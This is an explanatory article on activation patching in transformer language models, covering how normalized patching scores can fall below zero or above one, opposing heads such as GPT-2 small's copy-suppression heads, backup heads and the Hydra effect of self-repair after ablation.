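# Negative and above-full effects in activation patching, and how figures hide them

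## How activation patching works and what its scale means

Activation patching is a method for finding which parts of a neural network produce a given behaviour. An experimenter runs the network on one input and stores some of its internal values, called activations. They then run it on a second input and replace one activation with the corresponding value from the first run. If the output changes, the replaced activation carried something that the behaviour depends on. The method belongs to mechanistic interpretability, which tries to explain what trained networks compute in terms of their components. Researchers also call it causal tracing, interchange intervention or resample ablation.

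Researchers report most results on a scale where 0 means the patch recovered none of the behaviour and 1 means it recovered all of it. Some measurements fall below 0 or above 1. These values often show that other parts of the network oppose, duplicate or compensate for the mechanism a researcher has proposed, but they are easily lost when researchers turn experimental results into published figures.

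### The parts of a transformer

A transformer, the usual kind of language model, reads text as tokens (words or pieces of words) and outputs a raw score, called a logit, for each possible next token. At each token position it keeps a long list of numbers called the residual stream. The stream starts as an encoding of the token and its position, and every layer adds its output to it. Attention heads move information between positions. Each head takes a weighted mix of values from the current and earlier positions and adds the result to the stream at the current one. MLP (multilayer perceptron) layers transform the information at each position separately. After the last layer, a normalization step and a fixed linear map turn the stream at the final position into logits.

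Every component adds to the stream, so the stream's final state is a sum with one term per component. An experimenter can patch a single term, such as the output of one head, or the whole stream at one layer and position. Patching the whole stream is a much larger intervention because it brings over everything the earlier layers added at that position.

### The indirect object task and the three runs

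The standard test case is a task called indirect object identification (IOI), studied in GPT-2 small, a 2019 OpenAI model with 12 layers of 12 attention heads. Given the sentence "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to", the model should continue with "Mary". In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) proposed a circuit of 26 heads that is responsible for most of the model's performance on the task. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) still uses this sentence as its example prompt for GPT-2 small.

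The usual measure of success is the logit difference, here the logit for "Mary" minus the logit for "John". Wang and colleagues found an average difference of 3.56 over 100,000 generated sentences, and the correct name had the higher logit in 99.3% of them. A difference of 3.5 means the model gives the correct name about 33 times the probability of the wrong one. The subtraction cancels anything that raises both logits equally, such as a component that predicts only that some name comes next.

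Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, set out the procedure as three runs:

1. In the clean run, the model reads the sentence above, and the experimenter stores its activations.
2. In the corrupted run, the model reads an altered sentence, "When John and Mary went to the store, Mary gave a drink to". The right answer is now "John", but the experimenter still records "Mary" minus "John", so the logit difference comes out negative.
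3. In the patched run, the model reads the altered sentence again. At one chosen component the experimenter replaces the activation with the stored clean one, lets all later layers compute from there, and records "Mary" minus "John" once more.

The experimenter then repeats the third run for every component of interest, which for the heads of GPT-2 small means 144 patched runs.

The two sentences differ in one word. Everything they share (the language, the need for a name, the two candidates) stays the same in both runs, so patching cannot detect components that deal only with these shared features. Other corruptions let patching detect other components, and *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) discusses several for this sentence. For example, reversing the order of the names in the first clause changes their positions but not the answer, while substituting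 three unrelated names reveals nearly everything the task needs. A patching score therefore applies only to the pair of prompts, or set of pairs, used to measure it.

### Reading the scale

Raw changes in logit difference are hard to compare across prompts and models, so researchers divide by the gap between the clean and corrupted runs:

**normalized effect = (patched − corrupted) / (clean − corrupted)**

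Each term in the formula is the difference in logits between the same two answers. *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* (2026) applies the formula across all 36 layers of Qwen3-4B, and *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* (2026) applies it to models counting letters.

TransformerLens' *Exploratory Analysis Demo*, a tutorial for a widely used software library, works through the IOI case in GPT-2 small. Its eight prompts form four pairs, and each prompt serves as the corrupted version of its partner. The average logit difference is 3.55 on the clean prompts and therefore −3.55 on the corrupted ones, a gap of 7.1. A patch that scores 0 leaves the logit difference at −3.55, and one that scores 1 brings it to 3.55. A score of 0.5 brings it to zero, so "half recovered" here means that the model favors neither John nor Mary. Patching a head that scores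 0.1 moves the logit difference by 0.71.

A score below 0 means the patch moved the output further from the clean answer than it was in the corrupted run. Inserting an activation from the clean run, which normally leads to "Mary", made "John" even more likely relative to "Mary". A score above 1 means that "Mary" is more likely relative to "John" in the patched run than in the clean run.

A patching effect can be negative or greater than 1 because the clean and corrupted runs only fix two points on the scale, just as a Celsius thermometer can read below 0 or above 100. Zhang and Nanda write only that the value "typically lies in [0,1]". Shih, Winnicki and Darve (2026), in *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?*, instead define 1 as the gain from replacing the activation at a chosen layer and at every layer after it. They also note that this reference is not an upper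 bound, and that negative values mean movement toward the alternative answer.

A score of 0 does not show that a component is idle. Heimersheim and Nanda give a toy circuit that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". One attention head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron in the next layer raises the logit for "Prize" when it receives both words. If the corrupted prompt is random words and only the head's clean output is patched in, the neuron receives "Nobel" without "Peace" and does not raise the logit. The head therefore scores 0, although the circuit cannot work without it. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a textbook, adds that the clean value may not fit the corrupted context.

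### Noising and ablation

The procedure so far, patching clean activations into the corrupted run, is called denoising. It tests whether a component is sufficient to restore the behaviour. Noising patches corrupted activations into the clean run to test whether a component is necessary. The two methods can give different results. In the "Nobel Peace" circuit, noising finds the head, the neuron and both word encodings, whereas denoising single components finds only the neuron. When two components can each produce the behaviour alone, denoising finds both, but noising either one changes nothing because the other still works.

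The direction also changes what the numbers mean. If the formula above is used unchanged for noising, 1 means that the patch did no harm and 0 means that it did all the harm the corrupted prompt does. Many researchers instead count damage as positive, computing (clean − patched) / (clean − corrupted). *reward-lens* (2026), a library for studying the models that score responses during training, uses this convention, so 1.0 means that the patch "fully kills the preference". On this scale, a value below 0 means that the model did better with the corrupted activation than with its own, and a value above 1 means that it did worse than in the corrupted run. Wang and colleagues plot the plain change in logit difference, so helpful heads appear as drops and the two that work against the answer, 10.7 and 11.10 (layer first, then head, both counted from zero), appear as increases. Readers therefore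 need the caption to give the convention before they can interpret a minus sign in a noising figure.

Ablation removes a component's contribution without a matched prompt, by setting its activation to zero, to its average over a dataset, or to its value on some other prompt. Wang and colleagues found zero ablation noisy, since later components may rely on an activation's usual average as a constant. They instead used averages over sentences with three unrelated names, which keep the grammar but remove the information about each name's role. Ablation often has no corrupted run to supply the denominator, so researchers commonly divide by the clean logit difference instead. A score of 1 then means that no preference between the names remains, whereas on the noising scale it means the preference has completely reversed. In the TransformerLens prompts, a drop of 3.55 in the logit difference therefore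 scores 1 on the ablation scale and 0.5 on the noising scale.

### Direct and total effects

A component can affect the output directly or through later components. Its direct effect is how much its own term in the residual stream adds to the "Mary" minus "John" logit difference, with everything else held fixed. Its total effect is the whole change in the output when an experimenter alters the component, including changes that come through later components. Ordinary activation patching measures the total effect because it reruns all later layers.

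A layer's direct contribution to the output can differ greatly from its effect under patching. When TransformerLens splits the final logit difference into terms, layer 9 contributes most and layers 7 and 8 contribute very little. Yet patching layers 7 and 8 has a large effect. Wang and colleagues explain that heads in those layers write little about the answer themselves, but they direct the attention of later heads toward "Mary", and the later heads copy the name to the output.

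Not all published "direct effects" follow the strict definition. Wang and colleagues used path patching, replacing one head's output and freezing all the other heads at their original values, but letting the MLP layers and normalization recompute. Their figure for a head therefore includes the later MLP layers' response to the change. The difference may be minor in GPT-2 small on this task, since single MLP layers after the first matter little there, but readers comparing direct effects across papers need to know what each paper held fixed.

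### An invented example

Suppose that a network has five components that matter for some task or might do. All the numbers here are invented. The clean logit difference is 3 and the corrupted one is −1, so the gap is 4. Denoising each component alone gives:

| Component | Change in logit difference | Patched logit difference | Normalized effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | +2.8 | 1.8 | 0.70 |
| B | +1.6 | 0.6 | 0.40 |
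| C | +0.8 | −0.2 | 0.20 |
| D | −1.2 | −2.2 | −0.30 |
| E | 0 | −1.0 | 0.00 |

If we assume for now that effects add, patching all five gives 1.00, the same as the clean model. Patching A, B and C gives 1.30, a logit difference of 4.2 compared with 3 in the clean model. Patching A and C gives 0.90.

That last number makes A and C look like a nearly complete explanation, but they omit B, the second most important component. Their sum is close to 1 because they also omit D. B would have added 0.40 and D would have subtracted 0.30, so the two omissions almost cancel. Someone who judged candidate circuits by their closeness to 1 would prefer A and C to A, B and C, although the larger set contains every component that supports the answer. Heimersheim and Nanda describe the same problem in real circuits and call it unsolved: a researcher can find half of the helpful components, miss all the harmful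 ones and seem to have recovered everything.

The value reported for noising D depends on the sign convention. Corrupting D and keeping everything else clean raises the logit difference from 3 to 4.2. Counted as damage, this is an effect of −0.30, the same as under denoising. The denoising formula gives 1.30 for the same run.

Heimersheim and Nanda report that most patching effects are roughly additive in logits, which is one reason to prefer logit difference as a measure, but there are clear exceptions. In the TransformerLens experiment, patching the whole residual stream at the repeated name (the one just before "gave") recovers nearly everything in the early layers, and so does patching it at the last word in the late layers. The two scores sum to about 2 because both patches act on the same information at different points on its way through the network. The sum of separate effects can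 also be lower than the joint effect. When Zhang and Nanda patched groups of neighbouring MLP layers in GPT-2 XL, a larger model, the peak effect was typically at least 20% higher than the sum of the single-layer effects. In *Attribution Patching* (2023), which describes a fast linear approximation to patching, Nanda allows effects to be summed across heads in the same layer but not across a head in layer 7 and one in layer 8, where the second may depend on the first. Single-component scores are therefore good for forming a guess about a circuit, but confirming it requires patching the whole set together.

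### The heatmap

When there are a hundred or more scores, researchers usually draw a heatmap, a grid in which colour represents the normalized effect. One axis shows layers. The other shows token positions when the experiment patches the residual stream or whole layers, and head numbers when it patches single heads. For IOI, a heatmap of layers and token positions shows how information flows through the model. The strong colour is at the repeated name before "gave" in the early layers, then shifts to the last word of the prompt at layers 7 and 8.

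TransformerLens draws these grids in red and blue with the neutral colour fixed at 0, so D from the invented example would appear in the opposite colour to A. If the colours run from pale at 0 to dark at 1, D at −0.30 gets the same pale square as E, and a reader cannot tell a component that pushes against the answer from one that has no effect.

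## What an effect below zero means

A real component can score around −0.30, as component D did in the invented example, for several reasons. It may lower the score of the answer the model gives. The experiment may have put the network into a state in which its components stop working as usual. The wrong answer's score may have risen while the right answer's stayed the same. Or the component may have no effect, and a different sample of prompts would have given a small positive score. Researchers can usually tell these explanations apart with follow-up experiments, because each implies different results.

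### Heads that oppose the answer

The best-known opposing components are attention heads 10.7 and 11.10 in GPT-2 small, which Wang and colleagues found while tracing the IOI circuit backwards from the output. Using path patching, they replaced each head's output at the last word with its output on a sentence about three unrelated people. This lowered the logit difference for heads 9.6, 9.9 and 10.0, which therefore support "Mary", but raised it for 10.7 and 11.10.

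Wang and colleagues named heads 9.6, 9.9 and 10.0 Name Movers because they attend to a name and copy it to the output. To test the copying, the researchers took the network's state at a name, multiplied it by the head's weights as if the head attended to nothing else, and checked whether the name was among the five highest logits. It was in more than 95% of samples, against less than 20% for an average head. Heads 10.7 and 11.10 also attend to names, but they lower the logit of whichever name they attend to, so the researchers named them Negative Name Movers. When they repeated the test with the sign of the weights reversed, the name was among the top five in 98% of samples, against 12% for an average head.

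A head like this scores below 0 in an ordinary denoising experiment. In the corrupted run, the right answer is "John", and head 10.7 lowers the logit for "John". The patch replaces the head's output with its output from the clean run, which lowers the logit for "Mary" instead. The "John" logit rises and the "Mary" logit falls, so the logit difference ("Mary" minus "John") drops below its corrupted value.

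A negative score in ordinary patching measures a component's total effect, so it does not prove that the component itself writes against the answer. Path patching can test whether it does. Heimersheim and Nanda describe a component that writes to the output while a second component reads what the first wrote and partly cancels it. Unlike ordinary patching, path patching can distinguish this arrangement from a simple chain, in which the first component acts only through the second and so has no direct effect on the output.

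### How head 10.7 works

McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2023), in *Copy Suppression*, studied what head 10.7 does on ordinary web text. Its main job takes three steps:

1. Earlier layers predict a word that has already appeared. After "All's fair in love and", for example, they predict "love" again.
2. Head 10.7, working at the last word, attends back to the earlier "love", because it looks for whatever word the model is currently predicting.
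3. The head writes a vector to the residual stream that lowers the logit of "love". Other words, including "war", become more likely.

McDougall and colleagues call this copy suppression. They checked the second and third steps from the head's weights, without running the model on any text. For 95.72% of the tokens (words and word pieces) in the model's vocabulary, predicting a token makes the head attend most strongly to that same token. For 84.70% of tokens, the token's own logit is among the ten that fall furthest when the head attends to it. Many of the exceptions are function words such as "of" and "the".

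To measure how much of the head's behaviour copy suppression explains, they built an ablation that removes everything else. It keeps the head's output only from the 5% of earlier tokens that the model currently predicts most strongly, and from each of those it keeps only the part that lowers the token's own logit. They then measured how far the model's predictions moved, using KL divergence, which measures the difference between two probability distributions. If replacing the head's direct contribution with its average moves the predictions by 1 unit, the reduced head moves them by 0.231, so copy suppression explains 76.9% of the effect. The share is 82% when measured by the head's average effect on the model's loss (the penalty for giving the actual next word a low probability), but only 45% when measured by the average size of the change in loss, regardless of direction.

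Copy suppression accounts for the negative scores on IOI. The Name Movers predict "Mary", a word already in the sentence, and head 10.7 attends to that word and lowers the prediction, though not by enough to change the model's top choice. The right answer to an IOI sentence is always a word from the sentence, so the head consistently lowers the right answer. On other text, copy suppression can help. After "Millions of Adobe users picked easy-to-guess", copying the earlier name would give "Adobe" again, and the head lowers that prediction in favour of "passwords". A negative score on IOI therefore shows that head 10.7 lowers the answer on IOI prompts, but not whether it helps or harms the model in general. On average the head reduces GPT-2 small's loss, although McDougall and colleagues found almost as many predictions where it does harm as where it helps.

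When an experimenter ablates head 10.7, the later negative head, 11.10, often suppresses copying more strongly and partly makes up for the loss. Ablating negative heads one at a time can therefore miss much of their combined effect. Wang and colleagues' circuit reaches a logit difference of 3.27 without 10.7 and 3.13 without 11.10, but 4.07 without both, which is more than the whole model's 3.56.

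Copy suppression is also a source of self-repair. If an experimenter ablates the Name Movers, earlier components no longer predict "Mary" strongly, so the negative heads have less to suppress. McDougall and colleagues measured how much each later head's direct contribution to the logit difference rose after this ablation. The two negative heads accounted for 39% of the total rise across all later components. Reduced suppression does not fully explain this rise, however. Wang and colleagues found that 10.7's contribution became positive after the same ablation, whereas a head with nothing to suppress should only rise towards zero. McDougall and colleagues also found that the head's attention depends partly on information other than the predicted word, and they could not identify that information.

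### Why training might favour opposition

Wang and colleagues speculated that heads that make correct answers less likely help the model hedge, which might explain why training produces them. The usual training loss gives this idea some support. Raising a word's probability from 98% to 99.9% reduces the loss by only about 0.02 if the word is correct. If it is wrong and the remaining probability was on the right word, the same increase raises the loss by about 3. A component that makes very confident predictions less confident could therefore reduce the average loss even if most of those predictions are right.

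McDougall and colleagues found some support for this. Most heads in GPT-2 small make its predictions more concentrated and more overconfident, while head 10.7 does the opposite. But they caution that this effect may be a by-product and offer two other explanations. Many words become more likely once they have appeared in a text, so early heads may learn to copy indiscriminately and later heads to correct them. GPT-2 also uses the same matrix to encode tokens and to produce logits, which tends to make each token predict itself as the next one, and a negative head could cancel that tendency. The shared matrix cannot fully explain copy suppression, because they also found a weaker form of it in Pythia, a family of models that uses separate matrices.

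They suggested looking at versions of a model saved at different points in training, to see whether negative heads form alongside copying. *Copying Before Suppression* (Dahiya and Blondin, 2026) provides such evidence from Pythia. Early in training, these models prefer the repeated name on IOI. After 2,000 steps, the 160-million-parameter model chooses correctly on only 31.7% of prompts. Some heads already copy the repeated name at this point, but the head that suppresses that name in the finished model still gives it less than 1% of its attention. This share grows as accuracy recovers. When Dahiya and Blondin copied that one head's final weights into the early model, they recovered 35% to 68% of the total improvement in logit difference, depending on model size.

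Copying came first and suppression followed, which fits the idea that later heads correct indiscriminate copying. The experiment does not test the overconfidence explanation, and both explanations could be true. It also shows how much the sign of a head's effect depends on which name the head suppresses. The suppressing head in Pythia lowers "John", the wrong answer, so it helps on IOI, whereas head 10.7 in GPT-2 small lowers "Mary", the correct answer, and scores below 0.

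### An intervention that breaks the model

Head 0.10 in GPT-2 small also had a negative score on IOI, but the score was misleading. Zhang and Nanda compared two ways of corrupting the prompt. The usual method swaps the name just before "gave". The other keeps the words but adds Gaussian noise (random numbers from a normal distribution) to the encoding of that name, with a spread three times that of the encodings. They patched each head on 500 prompts and counted a head as detected if its effect was at least two standard deviations from the average over all heads.

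With swapped names, the only negative heads Zhang and Nanda found were 10.7 and 11.10. With noise, they also found 0.10 when they measured the effect by probability or KL divergence. Its effect was also negative when measured by logit difference, but too small to count as a detection.

Yet head 0.10 helps on normal IOI sentences. It attends from the second "John" to the first and passes on the information that the name is a repeat. Wang and colleagues' circuit has three heads that do this. With all three removed, the circuit's logit difference is 0.60, and restoring only head 0.10 raises it to 1.66.

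Zhang and Nanda found that the head's attention between the two mentions largely disappears under noise. The head is in the first layer, so it reads the damaged encoding directly. They suggest that the effect is negative because noise breaks the head's normal behaviour, though they call their evidence tentative. Noise also disturbs later parts of the network. On clean prompts, the Name Movers give the correct name 0.58 of their attention on average. Swapping the names exchanges the two names' roles, but noise leaves the Name Movers dividing their attention between them, at 0.26 and 0.21. Patching in the clean values of the heads that steer the Name Movers brings the normalized logit difference to 1.04 after a swap, but only 0.49 after noise.

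The same problem appears on a task where the model must complete "The war lasted from the year 1745 to the year 17" with a number above 45. When Zhang and Nanda corrupted the prompt by replacing 45 with 01, no head scored negative on logit difference or probability, and only head 10.7 did on KL divergence. When they used noise instead, heads 6.1, 8.6 and 9.5 scored negative on logit difference. Head 6.1 scored positive on probability and KL divergence in the same experiment, so its negative score is hard to interpret as a property of the head.

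Repeating the experiment with a different corruption is therefore a good test. Heads 10.7 and 11.10 pass it because their effects on logit difference are negative with both swapped names and noise. The effects were also negative when Zhang and Nanda corrupted the two names in the first clause instead of the name before "gave".

A second control replaces the activation with a random vector of the same length. If this gives the same result as the real patch, the effect comes mainly from removing the original activation rather than from what replaced it. Dahiya and Blondin used this control on the residual stream at the second mention of the repeated name. In the early 160-million-parameter model, patching there raised the logit difference from −0.753 to 0.200, and random vectors raised it to 0.167. On a scale that counts damage as positive, both effects are negative. In the finished model,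 both replacements cut the logit difference from 3.790 to about −0.33.

All four results lie close to zero, so the sign of the effect depends largely on which answer the model preferred beforehand. Heimersheim and Nanda warn more generally that a patch which only damages the model moves its predictions closer to uniform, lowering the probability of the answer it favoured. In a corrupted run the favoured answer is the wrong one, so this damage raises a denoising score and cannot explain a negative one. In an ablation, it can make a component look harmful when the model was already wrong. Dahiya and Blondin's other results show that disruption does not always act this way, since a random vector at the name mentioned only once lowered the early model's logit difference by a further 3.536.

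### A wrong answer that gains

The logit difference has two terms, and a change in either can make the effect negative. Suppose the invented task is IOI, and the corrupted run gives "Mary" a logit of 12 and "John" a logit of 13. Patching component D takes the difference from −1 to −2.2. The logit for "Mary" may have fallen to 10.8, or the logit for "John" may have risen to 14.2. The normalized effect is −0.30 either way, even though D lowers the score of "Mary" in the first case and supports a rival answer in the second.

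Dahiya and Blondin found copying heads in early Pythia models that raise the logit of the repeated name, which is the wrong answer on IOI. To confirm this, they changed only the information these heads received from the first mention of that name, so that it carried the other name. The heads' contribution moved towards the other name in every model they tested.

Heimersheim and Nanda recommend checking the score of each answer separately. A single raw logit has no fixed baseline, because adding the same amount to every logit doesn't change the model's predictions. Researchers can subtract the average logit first, or use log probabilities. A name swap also complicates the check, because it makes "John" the answer in the corrupted run, and a purely opposing head such as 10.7 then moves both logits, as described above. Ablating the component in the clean run gives a clearer result. If the "Mary"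 logit rises and the "John" logit doesn't change, the component was lowering the answer. If the "John" logit falls, the component was supporting the rival.

Dahiya and Blondin also use a stricter measure, the three-name margin, which is the correct name's logit minus the larger of the logits for the repeated name and a name absent from the prompt. The margin improves only if the correct name gains on both. They tested it by replacing the copying heads' outputs with averages over prompts in which no name repeats. Averaging over many names also avoids introducing a competing name, which an activation from a single prompt could do. The ordinary logit difference improved in all four models, with 95% confidence intervals above zero. The three-name margin also improved in all four, but its interval stayed above zero in only two. In the other two models, the heads raise the repeated name's logit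 relative to the correct name's, but it is uncertain whether removing them helps the correct name against names in general.

### Sampling noise

Most of the 144 heads in GPT-2 small do almost nothing on IOI. Their measured effects scatter around zero, so about half will be negative in any sample of prompts. The TransformerLens tutorial uses only eight prompts, so a pale negative square in its heatmaps may just be noise.

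Zhang and Nanda's threshold of two standard deviations identifies heads whose effects stand out from the rest, but it is a poor test of whether a particular effect is really negative. The standard deviation is calculated across heads, whereas sampling noise depends on the variation across prompts. If all 144 effects were normally distributed noise, the rule would still flag six or seven heads, about half of them negative. A few heads with very large effects can also raise the threshold enough to hide smaller effects that are real.

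A confidence interval calculated over prompts can show whether the average effect is below zero, provided it accounts for similarities between the prompts. Wang and colleagues generated their IOI sentences by filling 15 templates with names, places and objects. Five hundred such sentences provide less independent evidence than 500 written separately, so an interval that treats them as independent will be too narrow if the effect varies between templates. Dahiya and Blondin account for this by resampling in two stages, first drawing templates at random and then drawing prompts from each one.

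Selecting heads by their scores causes another problem, because the most negative of 144 scores in one sample is probably partly due to chance. The same head will tend to look less negative in the next sample. Dahiya and Blondin therefore chose candidate heads on one set of prompts, ranked them on a second and measured their effect on a third, which shared no names or templates with the prompts that supplied the replacement values. A researcher who already has a heatmap can similarly retest its most negative components on new prompts.

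### How common opposing heads are

The two negative heads in GPT-2 small are 1.4% of its heads. McDougall and colleagues applied their test for copy suppression to the larger GPT-2 Medium, and the two heads that stood out most were among its three most negative heads on IOI.

In *Causal Head Gating*, Nam, Conklin and colleagues (2025) tested all heads together in newer models. They multiplied each head's output by a gate, a number between 0 and 1. Keeping the model's weights fixed, they adjusted all the gates so that the model predicted the correct text as well as possible. They fitted the gates twice, once with a slight push towards 1 and once with a slight push towards 0. A head is *facilitating* if its gate stays high despite the push towards 0, *interfering* if its gate goes low despite the push towards 1, and *irrelevant* if its gate follows the push. When they switched off interfering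 heads one after another, the correct text became more likely, as expected.

They applied this to four Llama 3 models with 1 to 8 billion parameters, on mathematics, common-sense questions and syntax, and repeated each fit with ten random seeds. Between 0% and 1.3% of heads were interfering in all ten fits, while between 14% and 59% were interfering in at least one. In the 8-billion-parameter model on mathematics, for example, about 10 of the 1,024 heads were interfering in all ten fits and more than 200 in at least one.

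Nam and colleagues propose that the gap arises because these models contain several overlapping groups of heads, each able to do the task. Each fit selects one group, and a head that helps one group can interfere with another. If so, the number of opposing heads in a model depends on which other heads are active. Only the smaller percentages describe heads that interfere consistently, and even those are not directly comparable with the count for GPT-2 small, because a gate reflects a head's average effect over a whole dataset. A head like 10.7, which lowers right answers in some places and wrong ones in others, may therefore not count as interfering.

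Two papers from 2026 report further examples of harmful heads, but they count something different. Ren, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Why Are LLMs Confidently Wrong?*, applied causal head gating to Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-2-9B and Mistral-7B. Switching off a small number of heads, typically six to eight, made the models' confidence match their accuracy more closely without loss of accuracy on multiple-choice questions. Many of these heads support confident wrong answers. They are not opposing components, because they work in favour of the answer the model gives, even though they work against the correct one. Ren and colleagues' formula for "interfering" heads picks out those whose gates follow the push, which Nam and colleagues call irrelevant. This does not change which heads are switched off, because Ren and colleagues treat interfering and irrelevant heads alike.

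Dahiya and Blondin found that 21 of 144 heads in the early 160-million-parameter Pythia model harmed the correct answer, as did 17 of 384 in the 410-million model and 22 of 128 in the 1-billion model. These models still ranked the wrong name above the correct one, so here too the heads supported the answer the model gave. The counts come from a first screening, and a second 160-million model with the same design had only 12 such heads.

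Heads that consistently oppose the answer therefore seem to be a small minority in the newer models tested, but heads that interfere under some conditions are common. These counts exclude MLP layers, though late MLP layers can also lower the leading token's score and counteract earlier layers.

### Telling the causes apart

A single score can have more than one cause. The confidence interval and the separate logits are sensible first checks because they need only results from the original experiment, while the other tests require new runs.

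| Cause | Sign of it | Test |
|---|---|---|
| The component opposes the answer | The score stays negative under different corruptions | Ablate the component in the clean run and see whether the answer's own logit rises; use path patching to check for a direct effect |
| The intervention breaks the model | The score is negative with Gaussian noise but not with swapped names | Repeat with another matched prompt; compare with a random vector of the same length |
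| The wrong answer gains | The rival's logit rises while the answer's barely moves | Read each logit separately; use the three-name margin |
| Sampling noise | The score is small and changes sign between samples | Calculate a confidence interval that allows for shared templates; repeat on new prompts |

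## How later components compensate for an ablation

Later components can react to an ablation and offset part of the damage, which researchers call self-repair. An important component can therefore have an ablation score near zero.

### Releasing opposition and recruiting a backup

In another invented network, the clean logit difference is 3.0. Component A adds 2.0 to it, a later component, D, reads A's output and subtracts 0.8, and other components supply the remaining 1.8. If an experimenter ablates A, D writes nothing, so A's total effect is only 1.2, although its direct effect is 2.0. Dividing the total effect by the clean logit difference gives A a score of 0.40, whereas the direct effect would give 0.67.

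Now replace D with a backup, B, which writes nothing while A is working and adds 0.8 when A is gone. Ablating A again lowers the logit difference by 1.2, and A again scores 0.40. In the first network, the ablation released opposition that was already there. In the second, it recruited a component that had been idle. Ablating the components in other combinations gives different results:

| What the experimenter ablates | Network with D | Network with B |
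|---|---|---|
| A alone | Drop of 1.2 | Drop of 1.2 |
| D or B alone | Rise of 0.8 | No change |
| Both together | Drop of 1.2 | Drop of 2.0 |
| Sum of the two separate results | Drop of 0.4 | Drop of 1.2 |

In both networks, ablating the two components together does 0.8 more damage than the sum of the damage from ablating each one alone. This excess shows that compensation took place, but not which kind. Ablating only the second component distinguishes the two networks.

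If D subtracted the full 2.0, or B supplied the full 2.0, A would score zero. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) describe these two extremes as toy models in *The Hydra Effect*. In the first, A makes no net difference to the answer even in the intact network, because D always cancels its effect. In the second, the answer depends on what A contributes, but B can contribute the same thing.

### Backup heads in the indirect object task

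Wang and colleagues found the first well-known case in GPT-2 small. After they ablated the three Name Movers, other heads, which they called Backup Name Movers, began to copy the correct name to the output instead. Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) measured the backups' effect in *Conditional Co-Ablation*. On their prompts, the clean logit difference was 2.57, and ablating all three Name Movers changed it by only 0.28. Dividing by the clean value gives a score of 0.11 for the heads that normally write the answer. Ablating the Name Movers and the eight backups together did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their individual effects.

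Gong and colleagues also ablated the Name Movers while freezing the normal outputs of the heads their method had identified as backups, so that these heads could not react. The logit difference then fell sharply, which confirms that their reaction had been preserving the behaviour. The two negative heads also contribute to the compensation on this task, because they oppose the correct answer less when the Name Movers are ablated.

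These heads are called "backup" heads because of what they do on IOI prompts. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (Rushing and Nanda, 2024) reports that some of them copy names on more general text even when nothing is ablated. The backups also start copying on IOI prompts if an experimenter gives them the residual stream that the Name Movers normally read. They therefore seem to be ordinary name-copying heads that copy little on IOI because earlier heads have already copied the name.

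### The Hydra effect

McGrath and colleagues looked for compensation in a larger model by comparing direct and total effects. They used a 7-billion-parameter model from Google DeepMind's Chinchilla family and 1,209 factual prompts, such as "Honus Wagner professionally plays the sport of". For each attention layer and MLP layer, they measured two things:

1. For the direct effect, they passed the layer's output straight through the final map to the logits, with the normalization fixed at its clean value, and read the logit of the model's top answer.
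2. For the total effect, they replaced the layer's output with its output on another prompt and recorded the change in the same logit. They used 15 replacement prompts.

"The Hydra Effect" compares a layer's direct effect on the output with the total effect of ablating that layer. The researchers expected the total effect to be at least as large as the direct effect, because an ablation removes what the layer writes and may also disrupt later layers that use it. For most prompts and layers, the direct effect was larger.

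McGrath and colleagues remeasured every layer's direct effect after each ablation. In the examples they show, ablating one attention layer left most later attention layers almost unchanged, but layer 20 added much more to the top answer's logit than before. They named this the Hydra effect, after the monster that grows new heads when one is cut off. Late MLP layers also compensated for the ablation, by lowering the top answer's logit less than they did in the intact model.

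At the middle layers, where compensation was strongest, the two changes together restored about 70% of the lost logit. A total effect measured there is therefore about 30% of the direct effect. Compensation was incomplete for every attention layer after layer 13. It was most predictable at layer 23 of 32, where it explained 92% of the variance in how later layers changed.

The mix of compensation also depended on which layer was ablated. Later attention layers contributed more after early ablations, whereas after ablations at layer 23 almost all of the response came from MLP layers that suppressed the answer less than before. The most regular compensation in the study was therefore mainly a reduction in suppression, although the name "Hydra effect" suggests that other components begin to promote the answer.

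Wang and colleagues suspected that backup heads come from dropout, which switches off random parts of a network during training so that it learns not to rely on any one of them. But Chinchilla was trained without dropout and still compensates for ablations. McGrath and colleagues conjecture that training may occasionally break components and so favor redundancy.

### Single heads on ordinary text

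The Hydra study ablated whole layers on one kind of prompt. Rushing and Nanda tested single attention heads on ordinary text. They ran Pythia-1B on one million tokens of its training data, replaced each head's output in turn with its output on unrelated text, and recorded the logit of the actual next word. They define the amount of repair as

**self-repair = change in the logit − change in the head's direct effect**

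If a head contributes 0.5 to the correct logit and ablating it lowers that logit by only 0.2, later components have compensated for the other 0.3.

Each head contributes strongly on only a few tokens, so Rushing and Nanda also measured repair on the 2% of tokens where a head's direct effect was largest. Many heads in the later layers of Pythia, GPT-2 and Llama models showed repair. The repair was usually incomplete, and ablating a head still caused a small but noticeable loss.

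These averages hide large differences between tokens. When Rushing and Nanda plotted 5,000 individual tokens for several heads in Pythia-410M, the repair was often much smaller or much larger than the head's direct effect. When it is larger, ablating a head that supports the correct word raises that word's logit, so the head scores below 0 on a scale that counts damage as positive. Overcorrection is therefore another possible cause of a negative score, and a head with such a score may still support the correct word. For head 20.14 in the same model, Rushing and Nanda found no clear relation between its direct effect on a token and the result of ablating it.

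#### Repair by normalization

Some repair requires no reaction from any later head or MLP layer. Before computing the logits, the model divides the residual stream by a number, S, which is proportional to the stream's overall size. An ablated head has usually been writing in roughly the same direction as the rest of the stream, so removing its output makes the stream smaller. The model then divides by a smaller number, S′, and everything left in the stream has a larger effect on the logits. For a head in the last layer, with no other components after it, the result is

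**change in logit = (S/S′ − 1) × logit + (S/S′) × change in direct effect**

Suppose the correct word's logit is 10 (relative to the average logit), the head contributes 0.5, and S/S′ is 1.02. The first term is +0.20 and the second is −0.51, so the logit falls by 0.31. If the head contributed only 0.15, the second term would be −0.153 and the logit would rise by about 0.05, even though the ablation removed support for the word. A logit difference is less affected, because the ratio multiplies only the gap between the two answers. For the average IOI logit difference of 3.56, a ratio of 1.02 adds about 0.07.

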